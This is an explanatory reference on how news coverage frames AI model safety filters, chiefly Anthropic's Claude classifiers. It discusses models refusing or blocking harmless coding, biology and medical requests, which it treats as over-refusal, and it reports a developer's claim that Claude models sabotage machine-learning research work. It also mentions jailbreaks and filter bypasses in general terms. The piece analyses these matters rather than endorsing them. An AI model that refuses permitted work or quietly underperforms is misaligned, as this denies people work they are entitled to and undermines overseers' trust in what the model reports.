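# How media coverage frames AI model safety restrictions and what it omits

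## Safety restrictions, false alarms and news framing explained

A safety restriction is any measure a company uses to stop or limit a large AI model's help with a request in order to prevent harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. These restrictions also stop some programmers, doctors and students from getting help when they ask about software flaws or viruses for ordinary reasons.

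News outlets and social media users report both on harmless work that a safety filter stopped and on people who got past a filter. Readers' beliefs depend partly on which facts a story emphasizes and which it omits. Judging those choices takes some knowledge of how the filters work and a few concepts from research on news. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that it called conservative, and people soon complained that they were too strict or too weak. Outsiders can check only some of what Anthropic reports about its own filters.

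### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens Claude, attaches a folder of source code and types "check my code for security holes".

Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and when the model itself declines, that is called a refusal. A request this ordinary should be answered, but models sometimes decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal.

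A safety classifier, a separate AI system, runs alongside the model and blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two stages of this screening for the model Claude Opus 5. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). If the probe flags something, a second model checks the input and the output. The screening covers everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. So the programmer's six words may be fine while something in the folder, such as old attack code kept as a test case, triggers the block.

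The system then usually sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of leaving it unanswered. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the system re-runs the request on an older model in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, which can trigger the same block again because the original request is still in the conversation. The older model has its own filters, so it may also block the request. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning are not re-run on another model.

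Developers who build Claude into their own software instead receive a reply with status code 200, which means success on the web, and a stop reason, unless they have set up fallbacks. If their program doesn't check the stop reason, it may well show the user a blank response, which the user will reasonably take for a bug.

The notice can be vague. A user thread that the security site OffSeq reposted as *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* quotes one from Fable 5's first weeks. According to the notice, safety measures had "flagged something in this session", which sometimes happens with "safe, normal conversations". It did not identify the topic or line that triggered the flag, so users who report being blocked for a single word are often guessing at the cause.

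Whether our programmer gets blocked depends on the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists scanning source code for vulnerabilities as permitted on Opus 5 and 5.5. Requests to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) or scan compiled programs may fall back to an older model. It is less clear whether Fable 5 would block the programmer.

### Six things that look alike

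From the user's chair, several different events look like "Claude wouldn't do it".

| Event | What causes it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model, as its developer trained it | A reply that declines |
| Classifier block | A separate screening system | A notice or an error, and no answer |
| Fallback | The same screening system | An answer from a less capable model |
| Account ban | The company, usually over a pattern of use | No access |
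| Usage limit | The subscription plan | A wait, or a bill |
| Software fault | A bug or a botched product change | Errors, blanks or worse answers |

The last two rows have nothing to do with safety, but news stories merge the rows anyway. The news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* uses "refusing" in its headline, though the complaints in it mostly concern classifiers. The reporter's wording is understandable, since Anthropic's help pages also use "refusals" for classifier blocks when they explain billing. The difference still matters because a company fixes over-refusal by retraining the model and an oversensitive classifier by adjusting the classifier, and because a user who got a fallback did get an answer.

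Announcements about safety restrictions can also include usage limits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 as the model returned from a government-ordered suspension, described a stricter classifier. It also said that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and would pay extra to use it after that. A subscriber who found the model unavailable that week could have run into either the classifier or the usage limit. Fortune (2026) discussed complaints about Fable 5's limits alongside earlier complaints from developers that quiet changes had degraded the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune fairly linked the two as matters of openness with users, but a hurried reader could conclude that a safety filter had made Claude Code worse.

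### Dual use and the two kinds of error

Filters make mistakes on code and biology because so much of both is dual use, meaning it can serve protective or harmful purposes. Defenders and attackers may run the same scan for software flaws, whether to fix them or to break in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Harmless and harmful requests may use the same words and differ only in who is asking and why, which a classifier mostly cannot detect.

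A harmless request that the filter blocks is a false positive. A harmful request that it lets through is a false negative. In the simplest description, the classifier gives each request a danger score *s* and blocks the request when *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. The two error rates are then

- false positive rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the request is harmless)
- false negative rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the request is harmful)

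Lowering the threshold *t* makes the filter stricter, so the false negative rate falls or stays the same, while the false positive rate rises or stays the same. Both rates can be zero at the same threshold only if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and dual use makes that almost impossible.

In a hypothetical example, a filter screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At a lenient setting, it blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000 false positives, and 90% of the harmful ones, missing ten. At a stricter setting, it blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000, and 99% of the harmful ones, missing one. The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That trade-off is very good if one of the nine would have led to an epidemic, but terrible if all nine were clumsy attempts at spam.

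At both settings, more than 99% of the requests the filter blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. "Nearly everyone it blocks is innocent" and "it stops 99% of dangerous requests" both accurately describe the stricter filter.

Besides moving the threshold, a company can build a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones, which can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic reported doing this for biology in August 2026. It rewrote the written rules that the classifier learns from, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic was less specific about missed harmful requests, writing that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. By contrast, the classifier introduced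 on June 30 caught one reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, which it published after the model's return in July, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
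|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit writing, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but still block "a large fraction" |
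| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The request "Check my code for security holes" can fall into three of the four categories. If a scanner has already reported the flaw and the programmer wants it fixed, the request is benign. If the code contains flaws that any decent tool would find, it is low-risk dual use. If the code contains a flaw that only a top expert would normally spot, finding it is high-risk dual use, and the filter should block the request. The programmer cannot know beforehand which case applies, because they are asking in order to learn what flaws the code contains.

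The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software. Its post lists reverse engineering of malware as a benign use, but a later Anthropic help page warns that the classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis", which is nearly the same work. That page directs professionals to a trusted access programme, which gives vetted people a model with fewer restrictions. This is the obvious fix, since the classifiers cannot identify who is asking, but it helps only those who apply and qualify.

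The blocks in the low-risk row are deliberate. Anthropic calls them a safety margin, meaning that the filter blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to pass. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and described this as a tradeoff for releasing the model's other abilities widely. Because of the margin, a minor jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its restrictions) may unlock only something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor in this sense. That judgement suits the company, and readers can't assess it from the word "jailbroken" in a headline.

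"Safety margin" is a useful idea but also a convenient one, because outsiders can't tell a deliberate block from a mistake. Some false positives are plain mistakes. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes an earlier filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and warns that it could be set off by git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label versions of code. Presumably Anthropic didn't mean to block these as a precaution. But the post on Fable 5 attributes any block of a benign request to the margin, and if that is right, no false positive counts as a fault.

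The margin also changes over time. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. An accurate July story about a blocked programmer may therefore have been out of date by autumn.

### What a frame is

The standard account of framing in news research comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable. Frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. His example was the Cold War frame, in which US foreign news treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them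 and recommended American support for the other side.

Entman wrote, "Most frames are defined by what they omit as well as include". He borrowed an illustration from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. 72% chose the first programme when told it would save 200 people, but 22% chose it when told that 400 would die. A journalist could likewise describe a filter that interrupts 5% of sessions as leaving 95% uninterrupted.

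Entman also warned that a reporter can follow the rules of objectivity and still leave most of the audience with one interpretation, because scattered opposing facts are not enough to challenge the frame. A company's reply in the ninth paragraph of a story is an example of such a fact. He cautioned, too, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar drew a different distinction in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), his book on television news, between episodic stories, which present single events and individual cases, and thematic stories, which present general conditions and trends. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic stories to a telephoto lens and thematic stories to a wide-angle lens. Iyengar (1996) argued that television's reliance on episodic stories leads viewers to hold private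 individuals responsible for problems such as poverty and spares elected officials from blame. The experimental support is uneven, as many tests found effects in the expected direction that were not statistically significant.

The "hello" story used episodic framing when it reported an immunologist's post that Fable 5 flags the word "cancer". A thematic story would cover how often filters stop medical questions, at which companies, and what the filters prevent. Iyengar was not writing about software, so applying his finding here is a guess. If it does apply, episodic stories will lead readers to focus on one company's clumsiness rather than on a trade-off that any company with such a model has to make.

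Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, in *The End of Framing as We Know it* (2015), urged scholars to drop the general term "framing", and the disease example shows one reason why. In that example only the wording changed, while news frames usually change which facts appear, and the two may affect people differently.

### Four frames for stories about filters

The grouping below is this reference's own and comes from no published study. It applies Entman's four functions to coverage of safety restrictions.

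| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Harmless work gets blocked | A badly made filter | Incompetent | Fix it or loosen it |
| Control | A company decides who may know what | Private power, perhaps commercial motives | Arrogant or unfair | Openness, rival models, outside oversight |
| Failure | Attackers get through | A filter that people can bypass | Reckless | Tighten it, or withdraw the model |
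| Precaution | A capable model could help attackers | Malicious users | Some lost work is acceptable | Keep the filter and refine it |

The "hello" story mainly uses the malfunction frame. Fortune's report uses the control frame. It covered limits on AI development work that Anthropic had at first hidden from users, and researchers' anger about them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a launch-day report, leans towards the precaution frame and presents the rerouting of risky requests as part of how the product works. The failure frame fits any report of a jailbreak. Real stories mix these frames, and the "hello" story also uses the control frame when it mentions the hidden limits.

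Malfunction stories are about false positives, where a model refuses a harmless request, and failure stories are about false negatives, where it answers a harmful one. Loosening restrictions to reduce the first error tends to increase the second, and vice versa. A reporter who covers only one of them can therefore get every fact right and still recommend a change that makes the other worse.

### When a missing fact counts as an omission

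No story can include every fact, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if it was publicly available when the story appeared and would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion. The test applies to the whole story, not just the headline, because a headline has room for only about ten words.

A hypothetical news story from July 2, 2026 has the headline "Anthropic's AI refuses to check programmer's code for security holes". It describes one freelancer and one blocked request but never mentions that an older Claude model then took over the request. Anthropic had publicly explained this arrangement in its launch post on June 9. The omission hurts the company because it leaves readers believing that the freelancer got no help.

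Suppose the story also leaves out Anthropic's warning, two days earlier, that its new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. This is an omission too, because the warning shows that what looks like an accident was a choice. It is harder to say whom the omission favours. The company loses the defence that it gave notice, but it also avoids the question of whether programmers should have to put up with more false alarms.

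Other gaps in the story are not omissions. The reporter could not have mentioned September's looser filters, which did not yet exist. Anthropic had said publicly that it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, but this would not change what readers conclude about the freelancer's afternoon. If nobody has published how often the filter wrongly stops code checks, the reporter has not omitted the number, though saying that the figure is unavailable would help readers more than a second freelancer's account.

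## What large studies of AI news coverage have counted

To learn how the press treats AI in general, researchers collect thousands of articles and sort them by fixed rules, a method called content analysis. Recently, language models have done much of the sorting. The studies below measured how negative AI news is, where it is negative, and which dangers it discusses. None was designed to examine safety restrictions, so they mostly describe the general AI coverage that surrounds stories about them.

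### Caution in North American news

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked what lesson each news story about AI teaches. They searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024, and kept 8,924 articles with AI as a central topic. For comparison they added 4,000 articles that only mentioned AI or that matched the search by accident, as stories about Air India did. (The abstract describes all 12,924 as articles about AI, which is loose.)

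The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a one-sentence moral for every article, reduced it to a few keywords and rated the tone as negative, neutral or positive. The morals of North American articles tended towards words like "skepticism", "greed" and "bias", and away from "progress" and "collaboration". Piper and Pearman also listed cautionary keywords, including "accountability", "privacy" and "safety". North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories elsewhere to have at least one of them.

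Piper and Pearman first compared the tone of AI articles with that of articles on other topics, to test whether North American journalists worry more about AI or write more negatively about everything. They estimated that 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. For the comparison articles, the estimates were 40.8% in North America and 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. North American outlets were more negative than those in other regions in both sets of articles, but they were less negative about AI than about other topics.

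They then adjusted the 15.1-point gap for tone, in effect comparing negative articles with negative ones and positive with positive. Suppose, for example, that in every region 80% of negative stories and 40% of positive ones carry a cautionary moral. If half of region A's stories are negative and half positive, 60% of them are cautionary. If a fifth of region B's stories are negative and the rest positive, the figure is 48%. This 12-point gap comes entirely from tone, so the adjustment would remove it.

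In the real data, the gap shrank to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper was left out. The remaining gap was with China and India, since the adjusted difference from the Middle East was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

So about two thirds of the extra caution goes along with a generally darker tone. It is less clear what that proves, because a story that warns about AI will often be rated negative for that reason, and adjusting for tone then removes some of the worry that Piper and Pearman wanted to isolate. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. Both printed versions of the tone question also ask how the story portrays AI, which is an odd question for the comparison articles, since they are about other subjects. And "negativity bias" implies a neutral standard that nobody has. About two fifths of the Chinese AI articles came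 from China Daily, a state newspaper, and one could as easily say that its coverage is too positive.

Because of the regional difference, a harsh story about an AI filter in a US paper is still weaker evidence that the filter is unusually bad than the same story would be in Dubai's Gulf News. It is also weaker evidence that the reporter has a grudge against AI companies.

### Which risks the news emphasises

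Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked only at harms. They collected 31,252 articles from 115 news sites in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported effects of AI, summarise each negative effect and sort the summaries into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of risks. About 40% of the articles reported at least one harm.

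Among those articles, socioeconomic and environmental harms were the largest category in South Africa (44.6%) and the US (37.3%). Malicious use, which covers disinformation and cyberattacks, was the largest in the other four countries, with Australia highest at 38.6%. The US had the lowest share for malicious use, at 31.1%, so American readers were hearing somewhat less than readers elsewhere about the danger companies mainly use to justify their filters.

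In a broader companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gathered 42,853 articles from 168 sites in 27 countries. They used the same news database and months, so this is not an independent check, although they used a different list of risks. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations. Far fewer covered existential risks (7.2%) or environmental risks (1.9%).

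Content safety accounted for 8.3%. That category includes instructions for chemical or biological weapons, which biology filters are meant to block, but also child abuse material and sexual deepfakes. Its share ranged from 6.2% in Asia to 15.6% in the Middle East.

Because of paywalls and dead links, the team could retrieve articles from only 17.5% of its links for the six-country study and 26.2% for the 27-country study. Piper and Pearman's four North American papers all charge readers, so their American sample probably overlaps very little with the team's.

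### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

For the US part of the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues grouped outlets by their Media Bias/Fact Check political ratings. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% and 24.9%, respectively. Right-wing outlets trailed on socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 25.7%, while centre-right outlets had the highest share of any group, at 40.2%. The right-wing group is small, at about 460 articles.

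The examples are more informative than the percentages. Some right-wing reports of misuse claimed that the government was using AI to "push a leftist agenda". In the discrimination category, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that moderation systems flag negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men. A left-wing complaint that ChatGPT "relies on crude guardrails that can be easily broken" was categorised as a system failure.

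So complaints that AI companies control too much and complaints that they control too little are counted in different categories, each of which also includes unrelated topics. A story that accuses a company of censoring its users could count as "malicious actors and misuse", the same category as stories about the hackers the filters are meant to stop.

The choice of categories can also seem to reverse a result. In the six-country study, right-wing US outlets gave the least attention to socioeconomic and environmental harms. In the 27-country study, right-wing North American outlets gave the most attention to societal risks, at 58.8%. This is probably because the second study's "societal" category includes deception and political manipulation, much of which the MIT list puts under malicious use. Either result could mislead if quoted as "what the right worries about" without naming the list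 of categories used.

### Slow down or speed up

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a much larger collection to study a broader question, how people make sense of AI. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023.

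Their software represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and then groups similar words into clusters. One cluster from the tweets, which the researchers labelled "Job Replacement", contains "displace", "wages" and "being_replaced". They call such clusters "atomic frames", but these are closer to topics than to frames in Entman's sense, since a cluster of words doesn't show who is blamed or what remedy is proposed.

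The researchers identified three debates from the clusters and interviews: whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data, whether it is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Safety restrictions fit poorly into the last debate, because someone who wants speed may accept a filter in exchange for an early release, while someone who wants a slowdown may dismiss the same filter as an excuse for releasing early.

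The interviews are more relevant to the subject. When asked about trade-offs, some professionals denied that there were any or discussed only goals that support each other. In 2021, one of them wanted AI that could refuse a person with bad intentions by saying "No, I'm not doing that."

Anthis and colleagues also suggest, though they did not measure it, that careful messages lose part of their content as they spread. For example, a call to regulate because superintelligence is coming becomes "superintelligence is coming". If they are right, people will tend to repeat "the filter blocks some harmless work so that fewer attacks get through" as "the filter blocks harmless work".

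### Is the coverage negative?

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of The New York Times and, as Anthis and colleagues recount, found both a growing fear of losing control of AI and hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) reviewed the later literature in *Disappointment or hype* and found that English-language media mostly wrote about AI's expected benefits before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Studies of coverage since then conflict, with some finding more emphasis on risk and one finding that positive coverage still dominates.

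The newest counts conflict as well. Vicsek and colleagues had students hand-code articles from three leading US dailies and found a cautious tone. The largest count, from two European Union bodies, found mainstream coverage mostly positive (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*). *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers only headlines and found them mainly neutral. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports figures from Carma, which deserve less weight because the company sells media monitoring.

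| Study | Material | Places and period | Coding | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles | 12 outlets in four regions, January 2022 to September 2024 | Two language models | Negative: 33% in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI | Worldwide, January 2022 to July 2025 | Trained sentiment classifier | Mostly positive, under 30% negative |
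| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | Automated sentiment analysis | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles | Three US dailies, July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students | Cautious |
| Middle East AI News | 12,000 articles | 37 markets, 2025 | Commercial monitoring firm | 57% positive |

The figures conflict less than the summaries do. Even in North America, two thirds of the AI articles in Piper and Pearman's sample were not negative. The summaries "North American news is cautionary" and "AI news is positive" can both be true, because the first compares one region with others and the second compares good news with bad across a whole sample.

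The choice of outlets probably explains much of the rest. In the European count, many positive headlines were about start-ups that had raised money or won awards, and many negative ones were about insolvencies and a shortage of investment. A "negative" headline there was often bad business news, unrelated to whether AI is dangerous. Three elite dailies with their own technology reporters will print fewer stories of either kind.

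The tone of coverage also varies with who is speaking. Vicsek and colleagues found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own products, and Carma found that chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Stories about filters could be more positive for the same reason, because the company is often the only source on how its filter works.

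Headlines don't reliably reflect what their articles report. Axios' "Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards" would presumably be scored as neutral, though the story reported a large cut in interruptions for some users. Nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes without scoring the same set of articles in all these ways.

Critical coverage can also leave a company's main assumption unquestioned. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The two researchers found less hype than they had expected from earlier claims, but they also found that the coverage tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argued that this served the interests of large technology companies.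 A journalist can likewise criticise a filter throughout a story without asking whether the company should have released the model.

### Limits of automated coding

Researchers usually test a language model's coding against human coding with a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of items the model puts in a category that belong there, with recall, the share of items belonging there that the model finds:

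F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o's average score across the seven risk categories in the six-country study was 0.90 out of a possible 1. In the 27-country study, which used a much longer list of categories, it averaged 0.60, although two human coders had agreed almost perfectly on the same material. Allaham and colleagues judged many of the mismatches to be reasonable alternatives, but GPT-4o had chosen a plainly irrelevant category in 14.6% of the checked summaries.

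They therefore reported only the six of twelve broad categories that GPT-4o handled acceptably. The six they dropped included those where a blocked request would most naturally fit, such as user experience, poor performance and disruption of service. Their figures therefore cannot show whether stories about blocked requests were rare or common.

The prompt also affects the ratings. Piper and Pearman's published coefficients imply that Gemini would rate about 41% of North American AI articles as negative under one version of the prompt and about 30% under another. Both versions ask the same question, but the second puts it after the article instead of before it and opens by telling the model that it is an expert interpreter of stories. Piper and Pearman assigned the versions at random, so this should not distort the comparison between regions. It does make a standalone figure such as "a third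 of the coverage is negative" less reliable.

### A count of stories about safety restrictions

Model restrictions have no category in Piper and Pearman's keyword lists, the two risk lists or the frames that Anthis and colleagues publish. The closest thing in the European report is one sentence about chatbots that would not answer questions about elections.

General findings on tone cannot fill this gap, because they can group together stories that point to opposite remedies. A story about a filter that blocked a doctor's harmless question and a story about a stranger who talked the model into giving dangerous advice would probably both score as negative. Both could also yield "safety" or "trust" as a moral, and both words are on the caution list.

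A study that could settle the matter would start with the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, run for at least six months and include restrictions at several companies. It would need to cover the technology and security press as well as the big dailies. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) shows that large counts can include such outlets. Social media posts belong in a separate sample, since one angry thread can produce dozens of near-copies. The search terms would need to include "blocked", "guardrail", "downgraded" and "jailbreak", because reporters seldom write "safety classifier".

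For each story, the coders would record:

- what happened (refusal, classifier block, fallback, account ban, usage limit or software fault) and what the reporter called it
- whether the story covers false positives, false negatives or both
- the problem, cause, judgement and remedy, each coded separately, so that the four frames in the previous section could turn out to be wrong
- who speaks, and whether anyone outside the company assesses the filter
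- whether the story gives an error rate or only individual cases
- which relevant facts are missing, from a list of what was public on that date

In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) offers a partial model, which she tried out on British news about generative AI. It has separate categories for user experience and evaluation. This separation would help, since a reporter can describe a user's bad experience with a filter without concluding that the filter is a mistake.

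A random sample of about 385 stories is enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Detecting a difference between 50% and 35%, for example in how often left-wing and right-wing outlets mention the purpose of a filter, takes about 170 stories from each side. Two people should independently code a few hundred stories before a language model codes the rest, and the model should code only the items on which its answers match theirs. The list of missing facts will be the hardest item to automate, because it requires knowing what the reporter could have found out that day.

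## How user complaints about blocked requests become news

On Tuesday, November 24, 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models will try to "sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied the next day that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is running, but had limited some research skills in training. By Saturday, Pearl (2026) had opened an article for the technology site Gizmodo, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, with the exchange.

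A story like this takes little work to produce because the complaint is already public and quotable, the company has already answered it, and the reporter doesn't have to test anything. The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 in April reached the news less directly. They went through a bug tracker first, and a statistic became attached to them before they were reported.

### From a bug tracker to a headline

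When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it announced automatic filters against prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. The company said it was holding back a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and wanted to try the filters on a weaker one first. It also invited security professionals to join a new verification programme.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the security site Help Net Security presented its cybersecurity filters favorably, listing them as a feature in the headline *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Developers then found that the filters blocked ordinary work and reported this on Anthropic's public bug tracker for Claude Code on GitHub. The Register, a British technology news site, reported that such complaints had risen from a few a month to more than 30 in April.

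SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* briefly summarizes The Register's article. It lists work that users said the filter had blocked, including routine software development, computational structural biology and cybersecurity teaching material. Some users said Claude wouldn't process prompts in Russian. Others had an exemption from Anthropic for security work but said it didn't work when they used the API, the interface that connects other software to Claude.

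SC Media gives no monthly figures before April and doesn't identify who counted the complaints. It says complaints had "escalated dramatically since October 2025", which differs from the claim that there were a few a month until April. A filter introduced in mid-April could explain a sudden jump that month, but not a climb that began six months earlier.

GitHub reports are public and dated, so anyone can redo the count, but they would have to decide whether to include closed duplicates and reports from users who asked for something the filter should block. Opus 4.7 launched on April 16, so the total for April mixes complaints about it with complaints about older models. A weekly count broken down by model would be far more useful.

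### What thirty complaints can show

The number of reports depends on several things besides the filter:

reports = users × wrong blocks per user × chance that a wrong block leads to a report

If the number of users doubles, wrong blocks per user double, and people become two and a half times as likely to report each one, reports increase tenfold even though the filter is only twice as bad.

Growth in users was large. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune (*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*) that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April. If usage grew at the same rate, three complaints a month would have become ten with no change in the filter. Revenue is a rough stand-in for usage, since a few heavy customers can move it a lot, but Anthropic hadn't published user numbers. On this guess, growth explains a fair part of the rise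 in complaints but leaves most of it unexplained.

Duplicate reports can make a count of complaints too high or too low. Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, reported the same blocks on its forum, and at least two separate bug reports ended up in one long thread. Someone counting threads would find one complaint, while someone counting posts would find dozens, including some that consist only of "Same" or "got the same problem".

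Publicity makes people more likely to report problems. On the day Opus 4.7 launched, Brunelle wrote in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse* that several GitHub issues about Claude Code had been "shared around the internet and now are flooded with complaints". Those issues were about other grievances, but when the new filter arrived, the tracker already had a large, irritated audience who knew where to complain.

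The people who report blocked requests also differ from those who don't, a problem known as self-selection. A Claude Code tracker attracts programmers, so it will contain many blocked coding tasks and few blocked medical questions, however often the filter blocks doctors. Users who got their answers have nothing to report. Users blocked for good reason will probably stay quiet or describe their work as innocent, and readers see only that description.

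Readers can't tell from 30 complaints what share of requests the filter blocked, or what share of its blocks were mistakes, because only the company has the totals needed to calculate those figures. The complaints do make it likely that something changed, and they show which kinds of work to check.

A single report can also be more informative than the number of reports. If one approved customer did hit the filter through the API, the exemption failed at least once. Even then, the filter may not be at fault. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, tells people who are "still blocked" despite their organisation's exemption to check that an administrator has given them access and that they are in the right workspace. Some of April's failed exemptions may have been set-up errors of this kind.

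### The other complaints about Claude

The new filter arrived during a separate row, in which users had been saying for weeks that Claude had become worse at its job.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Anthropic lowers Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and reverses this on April 7 | Worse answers |
| March 26 | A bug makes Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some resumed sessions, until a fix on April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition |
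| April 16 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 with stricter cybersecurity filters | Blocked requests |
| April 16 | Anthropic adds an instruction to keep messages in Claude Code short, and removes it on April 20 | Worse code |
| April 25 | Opus 4.7 produces errors across Anthropic's products for several hours | Failed requests |

The complaints about quality also had a prominent post, a GitHub analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She argued that Claude now read fewer files before editing code and made more mistakes. Nolan reported on April 14 that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had replied that she was probably misreading some of the data. He said the model still reasoned as much as before, and Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full record of its reasoning. Many users suspected that the company was saving computing power.

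Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on launch day, set out the dispute fairly well. It reported that Anthropic admitted changing the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. It also included another theory, that users had got used to Claude and now noticed its flaws. The article quoted Claude's long answer to an analyst who had asked it whether it had got worse, but a model has no special knowledge of its maker's settings, so that answer isn't evidence either way.

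On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) repeated Laurenzo's words and the speculation about deliberate cuts. It kept Anthropic's denial but left out the theory about rising expectations and the admission about the default effort. A few paragraphs later, it mentioned the new cybersecurity guardrails. Axios didn't link the guardrails to the accusation that Anthropic had quietly made its product worse, but it gave readers whose requests were blocked that week little help in telling the two apart.

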